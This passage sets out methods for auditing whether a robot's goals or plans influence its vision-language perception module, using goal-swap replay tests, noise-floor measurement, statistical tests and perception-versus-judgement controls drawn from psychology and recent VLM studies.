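An auditor can check the inventory against the software. Sangchai and colleagues' arm uses ROS 2, a common set of tools for passing messages between a robot's programs. Programs can publish messages on a topic, answer requests through a service, or carry out a longer task through an action. ROS 2 can list these connections for each program, and any connection to perception missing from the inventory needs an explanation. The list has to include services because this arm's planner sends its requests to perception through a service, which a graph of topics alone would omit.

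A component graph shows that two programs are connected, but not what data passes between them. A text field called "query" might contain a fixed phrase or the user's full instruction. The graph can also miss shared files, databases and calls to another company's model.

Inside a neural network, the auditor can test for reachability. For a transformer, the auditor starts with a table that has a 1 wherever one token can attend to another and a 1 for each token paired with itself. Multiplying the table by itself and changing every nonzero entry to 1 shows which tokens can affect which others after two layers. Repeating this for the remaining layers shows which tokens can affect which others across the whole network.

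The extra multiplications are necessary because information can pass through an intermediate token. Suppose a mask stops the image tokens from attending to the instruction but lets them attend to a memory token, which can attend to the instruction. Information from the instruction can reach the memory token in the first layer and the image tokens in the second, so an auditor who checked only the direct connection would miss this path.

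The table also misses effects of position. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* explains that π0.5's position encoding makes attention depend on a token's position as well as its content. In a similar model, if an instruction came before the image but was hidden by the mask, lengthening it would still move the image tokens further from any visible token at the start of the prompt, which could change the image tokens' activations.

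Diagrams in papers can contain paths that the finished system doesn't have. For example, *FoMoVLA* trains with a connection from tokens that predict the future scene to the image features, then discards it before the model controls a robot. A computation graph recorded from one example run may instead omit paths that the system does have, such as a branch that runs only for certain instructions.

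A path in the graph from a goal to a perception module shows only that the goal could affect perception. A graph of the finished model also leaves out goals that influenced perception through gradients during training, and the auditor would need run-time logs to know which paths the robot used on a particular day.

### An inventory for the mug-fetching robot

Suppose the robot's perception module is a causally masked VLM that outputs a list of objects, and its planner is a separate language model. The VLM's prompt contains a system message, any earlier turns, the image and the request, in that order. The auditor has the robot's code, but an outside company hosts the VLM.

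The completed inventory could look like the table below. "None found" means the auditor traced the input all the way back to its source without finding the goal or plan. "Unknown" means the auditor had to stop tracing before reaching the source.

| Input to perception | Where it comes from | Goal or plan upstream? | Evidence and next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera frame | Camera, which the planner points | Plan, through the world only | The motion code sets the camera angle. Use recorded frames in tests. |
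| Crop of the frame | Region chosen by the planner | Goal and plan | The crop function takes coordinates from the planner. Record the full frame before the crop. |
| System message | Fixed text about listing household objects | None found | The complete prompt is the same for every task. Check it again after updates. |
| Earlier turns | Previous requests, images and object lists | Earlier goals and plans | They come before the new image, so they can affect its tokens. Start a new conversation for each test. |
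| Request after the image | Template with a slot for the instruction | Goal | It can't affect the image tokens but can affect the object list. Vary it in tests. |
| Detection threshold | Settings file for the current task | Goal | The file for fetching tasks lowers the threshold for the requested object. Vary it separately from the request. |
| Object memory | Labels saved during previous tasks | Earlier goals | Perception looks up saved labels for unclear objects. Clear the memory before each test. |
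| Robot position | Wheel sensors | Plan, through the world only | The position changes only when the robot moves. Replay it with the recorded frames. |
| Text input to the image encoder | The host's software | Unknown | The public interface doesn't show whether the encoder receives text. Ask the host for the code or a written description. |
| Cache on the host's server | Earlier requests, possibly | Unknown | The host's documentation doesn't mention one. Ask the host to turn off caching during tests. |

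## Replaying the same scene under different goals

An auditor can test whether a goal changes perception's output without any access to the module's internals. In a **goal-swap test**, the auditor runs the perception module on the same recorded input under different goals and compares the outputs. There are four steps:

1. Record the sensor input, along with anything else the perception module uses, such as the robot's position and object memory.
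2. Replay each frame under every goal, in random order, starting from the same state each time.
3. Save the output at the boundary of the perception module, before any other component processes it.
4. Compare the outputs for each frame.

Replay prevents the goal from affecting perception through the robot's movements, because the next frame is always the recorded one, whatever the planner decides. If the perception module's outputs still differ consistently between goals, the goal must have reached the module inside the software.

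The random order protects against changes over time. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts and images to several models in separate batches. The share of GPT-6 Sol's replies that chose a particular object varied by up to 8.1 percentage points between batches. An auditor who ran all the mug goals on Monday and all the scissors goals on Tuesday could mistake a change of that size for an effect of the goal.

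The auditor should enter each goal where a user would, so that it can reach the perception module by every path in the inventory, including crops and thresholds. Writing the goal directly into the module's prompt tests only that path, which the real system may not have. To test planning signals, the auditor keeps the instruction fixed and changes the plan, for example from "open the drawer" to "move the kettle aside".

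### Published tests with the image held fixed

The closest published test is *Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026). A vision-language model received a drawing of a red circle above a number line and reported the circle's coordinate to a client, who would move to exactly that number. One sentence in the prompt specified a simulated payment, which was highest either when the client ended at the true coordinate or when the client ended a few units to one side of it.

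When the payment rewarded accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL 3B reported the true coordinate in all 120 scenes. When the payment favoured a number three units away, it reported the true coordinate in only 20 scenes and exactly the favoured number in 87. The images were the same, so the payment sentence changed the report in 100 of 120 scenes. An ordinary goal such as "fetch the mug" offers no reward for a false report, so it may well have a much smaller effect. The result also doesn't show whether the payment changed the model's perception of the circle or only its report.

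One result in Guo and colleagues' experiment is closer to null. In their pictures, a partition hides one block from a figure called the director. The model had to list the blocks the director could see. It was then asked either which block the director meant by "the largest block" or which block it would move in response to those words. Switching between these questions greatly changed which block some models chose, but hardly changed the accuracy of their lists. On the main set of scenes, the 95% intervals for the change in accuracy lay within 4.4 points of zero. Because accuracy is an average, individual lists could still have changed in ways that cancelled out.

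*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) varied the clinical history that accompanied chest X-rays and found that irrelevant reports heavily influenced the models' decisions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) held a robot's camera view fixed and changed the instruction, but it compared actions, so it couldn't separate an effect on perception from an effect on planning. All four studies gave the image and the changed text to a single model, so a team whose planner is a separate program would have to build its own replay software.

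### Goals that contradict the scene

To reveal wishful seeing, the test needs frames in which the requested object is absent, and it matters which absent object the goal names.

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs with questions about objects in 3,000 photographs. Some questions named an object that was present, some named an unrelated absent object, and some named an absent object that would fit the scene. For a picture of a baseball game, the unrelated object was a statue and the plausible one was a baseball cap. Other questions assumed the plausible object was present, such as asking which logo was on the batter's cap. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. In the last column, a correct answer had to reject the false assumption.

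| Model | Object present | Unrelated object absent | Plausible object absent | Question assumes the plausible object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

"Fetch the mug" resembles the questions in the last column because it assumes there is a mug. An auditor who tested a kitchen robot only with goals like "fetch the statue" could find no problem with a module that often reports mugs that aren't there. Khayatan and colleagues chose plausible objects using statistics on which objects appear together, and an auditor could do the same with the robot's recordings.

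The test should also include scenes with many objects. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the prompts overstated how many objects an image contained, for example four waterlilies when there were three. Models often corrected the number when the image contained few objects, but followed the prompt more as the number of objects increased.

The goal could also make the module leave things out. Some frames should therefore contain an object that matters but is unrelated to the goal, such as a spill on the counter. The module may list the spill under "wipe the counter" but omit it under "fetch the mug", a problem that frames without mugs would not reveal.

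The frames also need to be reasonably independent. At 30 frames per second, 400 consecutive frames cover about 13 seconds in one kitchen and tend to share errors. The auditor should take frames from separate recordings or treat each recording as a single unit in the analysis.

### What to compare

For an object list, the simplest measure is whether the requested object appears. For positions, it is the distance between an object's reported locations under the two goals.

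Confidence scores can reveal effects that the list does not show. Suppose the ceramic jar's score as a mug rises from 0.42 to 0.47 when the instruction mentions a mug. With a threshold of 0.5, the list stays the same, but the goal has reached the detector, and in another frame the same increase could cross the threshold. The scores are therefore worth saving before the software applies the threshold.

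Similar averages can hide different behaviour in individual scenes. In a pilot study, Hasani Balyani compared reports based on an image with reports based on a sentence stating the coordinate. The payment moved the reports by an average of 2.70 units with the image and 3.00 with the sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the model reported exactly the favoured number in only 68 of 100 scenes with the image, compared with all 100 with the sentence. Some image-based reports went far past the favoured number, which offset those that stayed at the true value.

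Free text is harder to compare because "a white mug by the kettle" and "next to the kettle is a white mug" mean the same thing. The auditor can convert each caption to a list of objects with a fixed set of rules, or ask people or a language model to classify it. The auditor should hide the goal from whoever classifies the captions. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra classify models' written reasoning under neutral labels, and checked its classifications against those of two people who didn't know the hypotheses. One person agreed with it on all 36 samples and the other on 34. The auditor can also convert each caption to an embedding and measure similarity, but this may miss a small but important difference, such as between "a mug" and "no mug".

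### The noise floor

The **noise floor** is how much perception's output varies between repeated runs with the same input and the same goal. To measure it, the auditor runs each frame at least twice under one goal. If the object lists differ on 9% of frames between two goals, but also on 8% of frames between two runs of the same goal, there is little evidence that the goal affects perception.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the output should always be the same, but often it isn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature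 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited digits, so the order in which they are added can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor (GPU) divides up its sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

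*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how quickly these differences grow in three language models. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases. By the 20th token, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, the tokens never differed in 5,610 cases per model. These were text prompts, so a VLM would need its own measurement, but the pattern suggests that a one-word answer will have a lower noise floor than a long caption.

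Other requests can affect the results in a second way if the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. According to *DiFR* (2025), the parts a token uses can depend on what else the server is processing. If an auditor sent the mug and scissors requests at the same time, one could even affect the other.

### When to demand identical output

**Batch invariance** is the useful property here. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) defines it as bit-for-bit identical output for an input, whatever else is in its batch. The paper distinguishes batch effects from variation between runs under identical conditions and from changes in hardware or software. Auditors can't assume that optimised software is batch-invariant. Of 83 published GPU programs written by AI agents to which the property applied, 19 violated it.

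Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee identical outputs. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random choice of tokens, but preventing differences in rounding requires batch-invariant software. When Thinking Machines Lab used such software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a similar mode in the serving software SGLang, which also accepts a seed for each request. Speed rarely matters in an audit, so an auditor with a copy of the module should use a mode like this.

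If the model, software and hardware are fixed and a deterministic mode is on, a module with no goal input should produce identical output when the same scene is replayed under different goals. For example, a detector that receives only the camera frame gets exactly the same input whether the goal is "fetch the mug" or "fetch the scissors". If its output differs at all, either the goal has reached it or something else has changed, and the auditor should find out which.

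For a VLM whose prompt includes the goal, a difference in the last digits of its activations is weaker evidence that the goal reached perception. A longer instruction can change how the GPU divides up its sums, which can change the rounding even for image tokens that the attention mask prevents from attending to the instruction. Using goals with the same number of tokens reduces this problem.

An auditor usually can't expect identical output from a hosted model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that even the token probabilities from the GPT-4.1 API varied between identical requests. For such models, the auditor has to compare the effect of changing the goal with the noise floor, which is the variation between identical requests.

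### Four hundred frames without a mug

Suppose an auditor has 400 frames from separate recordings, none of which contains a mug. The auditor runs each frame once under "fetch the mug" and once under "fetch the scissors", and counts how often the perception module reports a mug:

| | Mug reported under "fetch the scissors" | No mug reported under "fetch the scissors" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug reported under "fetch the mug" | 4 | 18 | 22 |
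| No mug reported under "fetch the mug" | 2 | 376 | 378 |
| Total | 6 | 394 | 400 |

The module reported 22 false mugs under one goal and 6 under the other, an effect of 16 in 400, or 4 percentage points.

An exact McNemar test uses only the 20 frames where the two runs disagreed to calculate how likely chance alone was to produce a result at least this uneven. If the goal made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of two or fewer heads in 20 tosses is (1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰, or about 0.0002. Doubling it to allow for an imbalance in either direction gives p ≈ 0.0004. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect is 1.8 to 6.2 points.

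Random variation in the module doesn't invalidate this test, because it would add mugs about as often under one goal as under the other. A measure such as "the list changed in some way" has no direction, so the auditor would have to compare it with how much the list varies when the scene is replayed under the same goal.

Now suppose the two runs agreed on all 400 frames. If the true rate of disagreement were r, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.0075, so at 95% confidence the rate could still be as high as 0.75%. For a robot that processes 10,000 similar frames a day, that would mean disagreements on up to 75 of them. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 frames without a disagreement.

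A result that isn't statistically significant is even less reassuring when few frames disagree. With five disagreements, p can't fall below 0.0625 even if all five go the same way, as they did in one of Hasani Balyani's comparisons between image and text. To claim that a goal has no important effect, the auditor should choose a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Guo and colleagues used a margin of 10 percentage points for the accuracy of their models' lists, but a safety-critical robot would probably need a much smaller one.

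### Leaking the goal on purpose

A test may find no effect because the test itself is faulty. For example, the replay software might fail to pass on the new goal, or the comparison might discard the part of the output that changed. To check for this, the auditor needs a **positive control**, a run with a deliberate leak that the test should detect. The auditor could add "The user is looking for a mug, which is probably here" to the module's prompt, or lower the detection threshold for mugs whenever the goal mentions one.

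Adding a leak of known size shows how sensitive the test is. Suppose the auditor writes a program that adds "mug" to a random 5% of lists under the mug goal. In 400 frames, that changes about 20 lists, which the McNemar test should easily detect. At 1%, it changes about four. The test would usually miss this leak, because it needs at least six disagreements to reach p < 0.05, even when they are all in the same direction. The auditor can then state roughly how large an effect must be for the test to detect it.

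Hasani Balyani's experiment included a control of this kind, which replaced the payment sentence with a plain instruction to report a number three units to one side. Qwen2.5-VL 3B did this correctly from the image in all 120 scenes. Gemma 3 4B did so in only 19, partly because it misread many of the scenes. If the payment had appeared to have no effect on Gemma, that would have meant little, because even a direct instruction rarely produced the intended number.

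The auditor should also check that the module uses the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that one model answered "Yes" to every question regardless of the X-ray. Such a module could pass a goal-swap test because its answer never changes. To catch this, the auditor can keep the goal fixed and swap the image. When Hasani Balyani did this in 30 scenes, both Qwen models always reported the coordinate in the image they received.

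### Comparing whole distributions

The McNemar test suits yes-or-no outcomes. If the module's captions vary between runs, the auditor can collect several under each goal for the same frame and test whether both sets come from the same distribution. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses a permutation test to compare outputs from an original prompt and a changed one in this way.

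Suppose the auditor has ten captions of the same frame under each of two goals. The auditor measures the distance between the two sets, then randomly shuffles all 20 captions into two new sets of ten and measures again, for a total of 999 shuffles. If the goal has no effect, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so its distance should be typical of the shuffled distances. If none of the shuffled distances is as large as the original, p is 1 in 1,000.

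With several frames, the computer should shuffle captions between goals only within the same frame. Otherwise, the differences between a kitchen and a garage could hide the difference between goals. The auditor also needs enough captions per goal. Six captions, three for each goal, can be split into two equal sets in only 20 ways, and swapping the two sets gives the same distance, so p can't fall below 0.1 for a single frame.

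A kernel two-sample test provides a suitable distance. Here a kernel is a function k that scores how similar two outputs are. If z and z′ are separate outputs under one goal, and w and w′ are separate outputs under the other, the squared distance, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD² = average k(z, z′) + average k(w, w′) − 2 × average k(z, w)

If the average similarity between captions is 0.90 within the mug condition, 0.92 within the scissors condition and 0.85 between the two, the result is 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 × 0.85 = 0.12. The permutation test shows whether 0.12 is unusually large.

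*Model Equality Testing* (2024) developed tests of this kind to check whether a company's interface serves the model it advertises. An auditor can use the same method to compare two goals instead of two providers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that copies of the same model can differ considerably, even with a reputable provider, so the auditor should send both goals to the same service. If the service returns token probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* offers a simpler option, a permutation test on the probabilities of the first token. This test could show that a goal makes "Yes" more likely in answer to "Is there a mug?", even if the answer never changes.

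None of these tests shows what changed. The captions might mention more mugs under one goal, or they might just be longer, so the auditor still has to read some of them.

### Testing many goals

An auditor who tests 20 goals at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm if none of the goals has any effect. The Holm correction limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The p-value of 0.0004 from the mug example would pass. Guo and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects reported. It suits a search for goals to investigate further.

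Choosing the main comparison and the number of frames before starting also helps. In the first 20 scenes of Hasani Balyani's pilot, the payment appeared to move reports by a full unit less with the image than with text. Over all 100 scenes, the difference shrank to 0.3 units and was no longer significant. For the later studies, Hasani Balyani fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the results.

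### How the test can mislead

The easiest mistake is to test too few goals. A random sample of users' real goals supports a claim about ordinary use, and adding goals chosen to cause trouble gives some idea of the worst case.

Differences in length and wording can produce effects that have nothing to do with the goal. When Guo and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, saying that a computer program had drawn the picture, the rate at which GPT-6 Luna both gave a correct list and chose the hidden block changed by 13.3 points. The form of a question can also change the answer. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly in open-ended form and rewrote them as yes-or-no or multiple-choice. On one benchmark, the model then got up to 38% of them wrong.

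Goals should therefore share a template as well as a length where possible. Comparing "fetch the mug" with "bring the mug" shows how much wording alone changes the output. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) used three paraphrases of each instruction and repeated each prompt 16 times per image, which makes it possible to separate the effect of wording from random variation.

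The system may also behave differently in replay. A perception service might store its answer for each image and return it under the next goal, so the outputs would match whatever the goal. It might reject old frames because of their timestamps, or a test mode might disconnect the planner from perception. To check for such differences, the auditor can replay some frames under their original goals and compare the outputs with those the robot logged at the time. If they differ by more than the noise floor, the replay isn't reproducing the robot's system. Replaying the same frames with a deliberate leak should then reveal whether the service is returning stored answers, provided the auditor introduces the leak before the point where the service looks them up.

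## Telling changed perception from a changed report

Suppose a goal-swap test shows that a robot's perception module is more likely to label a ceramic jar as a mug when someone has asked for a mug. The goal may have changed how the module processed the image, or it may have changed only the label. The planner receives the same wrong label in both cases, but the remedies differ. If only the label changed, an engineer might fix the problem by rewording the request or by sending the planner an earlier result, such as the jar's outline. If the image processing changed, the engineer may have to block a path that carries the goal into the module, or retrain the module.

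Psychologists face the same ambiguity with people. In 1955, Bruner and Minturn showed people a broken "B" that could equally be read as "13". People tended to report a letter or a number, depending on which the experiment had led them to expect. Their expectations may have changed what they saw, or only how they named it.

### Before and after early vision

Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, argued that beliefs and goals affect seeing at only two points. They can direct attention to a location or property before the main visual processing begins, and they can affect how a person identifies the result afterwards. For example, recognising someone as Ms Jones takes both a visual representation of her and a judgement that may depend on beliefs about her habits and whereabouts. The processing between these two points, which Pylyshyn called early vision, works out the three-dimensional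 shapes of surfaces without access to beliefs or goals.

On this account, if someone mistook the jar for a mug because she wanted a mug, her error would be in identifying the object. Early vision would have given her the same shape with the same handle whatever she wanted. An auditor can look for this pattern by checking whether the module's outlines, positions and sizes stay the same when a change of goal changes its labels.

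Pylyshyn called a process "cognitively penetrable" only if goals and beliefs change its results in a way that bears some logical relation to their content. An effect fits this definition if "fetch the mug" adds mugs to the list and "fetch the scissors" adds scissors, but not if it comes only from the length of the instruction.

### Six pitfalls and six checks

Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of desires, emotions, language and the like on what people see. They argued that none of this evidence was compelling and traced the mistakes to six pitfalls. According to the commentary *Bottoms up! How top-down pitfalls ensnare speech perception researchers too*, the same pitfalls apply wherever researchers compare perceptual and cognitive processing, as an audit of a perception module does.

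The first is to look only for results that would confirm the theory. Firestone and Scholl illustrate it with the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly elongated. People once supposed that a defect in his eyes stretched everything he saw, but he would have seen his canvas stretched too, and the distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that thinking about unethical actions makes a room look darker. In the original study, people rated the room's brightness with a number. Firestone and Scholl had participants choose a matching grey patch instead. If everything had looked darker, the patches would have looked darker too, and the effect should have vanished. The effect remained, so it can't have been perceptual.

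If a VLM reports a greater height in centimetres for a mug on the counter when the instruction is "fetch the tall mug", an auditor could add a row of reference mugs to the image and ask which one matches it. If the goal increases the perceived height of every mug by the same proportion, the match should stay the same. If the model now picks a taller reference mug, a uniform increase can't explain the effect, but a distortion that affects only the mug on the counter still could.

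Other researchers have confused perception with judgement. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. In a follow-up, researchers asked some people how far away the target visually appeared, and others how far away they felt it was, taking nonvisual factors into account. Only the second group gave larger estimates after throwing the heavy ball. An auditor can vary the question in the same way, for example by asking how tall the object beside the kettle is and, separately, whether anything on the counter would do as a mug. It is more reasonable for a goal to change the second answer than the first.

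Another way to check whether an effect comes from judgement is to remove the picture. Firestone and Scholl point out that value and ease of action also affect distance estimates for places people can't see, such as Coney Island. An auditor can replace the image with a sentence describing the scene, as Hasani Balyani did in a pilot study. The payment in that study had about the same average effect with the sentence as with the image, so an effect of that size doesn't require vision.

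People may also give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Wearing a heavy backpack made people estimate hills as steeper, but not when researchers used a cover story that the backpack held monitoring equipment. "Fetch the mug" creates a similar pressure because it implies that there is a mug. The auditor can add to the instruction that the mug may be missing and that reporting its absence is useful. If the model then stops reporting mugs that aren't there, the implication probably caused the false reports. Firestone and Scholl also recommend asking participants what they thought the experiment was about. The nearest equivalent for a model is to read any reasoning it writes before the answer, although that reasoning may omit what affected the answer.

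In some studies, the pictures differ in more than the factor being tested. A live tarantula is more frightening than a plush toy, but it also differs in size, colour and movement. A goal-swap test avoids this problem by using the same frame for both goals, but the problem returns when an auditor edits frames to make comparison images. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026) gave VLMs tools for drawing on and cropping pictures of illusions, and found that JPEG compression could create false boundaries and colour differences that misled the models. Edited and unedited frames should therefore go through the same compression.

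The last two pitfalls involve attention and memory. A goal can change what people see by redirecting their attention, which is more like changing the input than changing the processing. The same-crop comparison described earlier tests for this. As for memory, a 1947 study reported that children perceived coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, but follow-up studies found the effect only when people judged from memory. An auditor should compare what the module reports while it has the frame with what it reports later from stored labels.

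### Replies to Pylyshyn and Firestone

Bruner, whose work started this line of research, held that all perception is categorisation. If so, there is no neutral view of the "B", separate from its name, that could have stayed the same. He could also cite a great deal of evidence, such as the finding that people need a longer look to recognise a black ace of hearts than an ordinary card. Firestone (2019), in *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”*, quotes more recent opponents, including Clark, who called the lines between perception and cognition "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing".

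Some critics accept much of what Pylyshyn says about early vision but think it shows less than he claims. *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999) objects that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one that most rival theories are about. Egeth (1999), in *The cognitive impenetrability of visual perception*, says spatial attention plays a special role in determining what people perceive. If attention and identification count as parts of perception, then goals can affect perception even on Pylyshyn's account.

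Burnston and Cohen take a middle position. They describe perception as a set of processes that share information widely, but they think perception as a whole could still be unaffected by much of what a person believes. For example, a square moving at constant speed seems to slow down when its leading edge has low contrast with the background, but this shows only that one visual process draws on another.

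An auditor who specifies which output a claim covers doesn't have to settle this dispute. If the planner uses labels, the audit has to cover labels, even though Pylyshyn would place them after early vision. Whether a system has any stage that the goal can't affect is a factual question, and for software the auditor can often answer it from the inventory of paths.

### The same board under opposite rules

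In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) showed 14 VLMs the final boards of four simple games and asked who had won or lost. The models judged each board under the usual rule, such as three in a row wins, and under the opposite rule. Average accuracy was 67.1% with the usual rules and 52.5% with the opposite ones.

The boards were identical, but the rule could still have affected how the models processed the image. Alam's controls are better evidence of whether it did. When the question was about the board itself, such as which player had more pieces, the two accuracies were 71.0% and 68.8%. When made-up words replaced "winner" and "loser", they were 65.4% and 63.1%. The gap returned once the prompt defined one of those words as a favourable outcome. A gap also appeared when the models received the board as text with no image, at 69.2% and 58.6%. The models seem to have had trouble applying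 an unfamiliar rule, while reading the board in mostly the same way.

### The instruction ladder

One of Pylyshyn's main reasons for separating seeing from believing is that some illusions persist even when the viewer knows the truth. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to people who know they are equal. A VLM might also say that one line looks longer, but it could be repeating what people have written about this famous figure.

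To separate these explanations, Watanabe made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the arrowheads or similar elements. For the 13 illusions with a choice between two sides, reversing these elements moves the illusion to the other side. The other 12 had yes-or-no questions, and their reversed version was another form of the illusion with the same expected answer.

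Watanabe then asked about every image at eight levels of an "instruction ladder". For the Müller-Lyer lines, they were:

| Level | What the prompt adds | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A false statement that the line opposite the illusion is slightly longer | Which line looks longer |
| 0 | Nothing | Which line looks longer |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances | Which line looks longer |
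| 2 | Nothing | Which line is actually longer |
| 3 | That the picture is an illusion | Which line looks longer |
| 4 | The kind of illusion | Which line looks longer |
| 5 | The name of the illusion | Which line looks longer |
| 6 | That the lines are the same length | Which line looks longer |

The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each tested with and without "thinking", which lets a model reason before it answers. Together they produced 460,800 answers.

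For the two-sided illusions, Watanabe used a measure called D:

D = n_ill / (n_ill + n_other)

Here n_ill is the number of answers that named the side favoured by the illusion, and n_other is the number that named the other side. The measure combines normal and reversed images and ignores answers of "same". A model that always outputs "top" matches the illusion in one version and contradicts it in the other, so its D is 0.5. A model whose answers always follow the arrowheads has a D of 1.

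The yes-or-no illusions need a different measure, because reversing them doesn't change the expected answer:

Δ = p(illusion answer | normal or reversed image) − p(illusion answer | control image)

If a model labels 95% of illusion images and 95% of controls as seeming to move, Δ is zero. The model is probably responding to the figure's general shape, since the controls lack the parts that cause the illusion in people.

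When Watanabe asked for the physical fact, illusion answers fell to 13% for Haiku without thinking, 3% for Haiku with thinking, and less than 1% for Sonnet in both settings. When the question was about appearance, between 71% and 89% of answers at level 6 matched the illusion, even though the prompt had stated the truth. Sonnet with thinking had a D of 0.85 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.96) and a Δ of 0.33. Haiku without thinking had a D of 0.55, so its high rate of illusion answers had little to do with which way the arrowheads pointed.

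For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer to the controls too. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs normally make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. In the control, the notches faced outwards, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of calls. Results were similar for the Fraser spiral, the Pinna–Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern. Both models also said the rotating snakes were rotating in the control. On the illusion images, Sonnet with thinking nearly always named the direction people would see, while Haiku named the same direction for every image.

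The false statement at level −1 resembles a goal that implies something untrue. On control images, Sonnet tended to name the line that the prompt had falsely called longer. On illusion images, 81% to 87% of the answers that named a side contradicted the statement. Wording may matter most when the picture contains no strong evidence, so an auditor who tests only clear pictures could miss the effect of wording.

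Watanabe warns that the experiment can't show whether the models see the illusion but know the truth, as people do, or have simply learnt how people describe such pictures. The correct answers to the physical question are similarly ambiguous. The models detected real 10% differences in length, size or brightness, but these differences appeared only in control images, without the arrowheads or similar elements. A model could therefore have recognised the Müller-Lyer figure and recalled that its lines are equal without comparing them.

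Wang and Wang give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They tested models on genuine illusions and on altered versions where the usual explanation no longer applied, for example because the lines really were bent. Without tools, the models were nearly perfect on the genuine illusions and well below chance on the altered ones. With tools, a model often drew a straight reference line beside a visibly curved one and then reported that both were straight.

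### A line and eleven dots

A less famous illusion reduces the risk that a model is repeating what it has read. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a picture with a short sloping line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. None of four VLMs named the illusion in 80 attempts. On average, 131 people judged that the line would hit between the fourth and fifth dots. Five VLMs also chose dots well below the top, and answered correctly in 2 of 299 trials.

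To find where the error arose, Watanabe and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They trained probes, small models that estimate a given quantity from a network's activations, using its activations for 68 similar pictures. From the vision encoder's output, a probe could estimate which dot the line pointed to, with an average error of about 0.7 dots. The model's answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom. The comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because the probe had training examples with known answers and the model had none. Still, the encoder's output clearly contained information about the target that the model's answers didn't reflect.

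Watanabe and colleagues then used the logit lens to follow the answer through the language model's 64 layers. They started the model's reply with the words "The line would hit the" and recorded the probability of each digit. The correct answer, "1", was the most probable digit at around layers 35 to 45, where its probability peaked at 40% to 50%. Later layers overwrote it, and by the end "1" had a probability of 4% and "5" had 29%. When the reply started with "The topmost dot is the", "1" stayed the most probable digit and ended at 94%. The picture was the same both times, so the difference came from the opening words of the reply.

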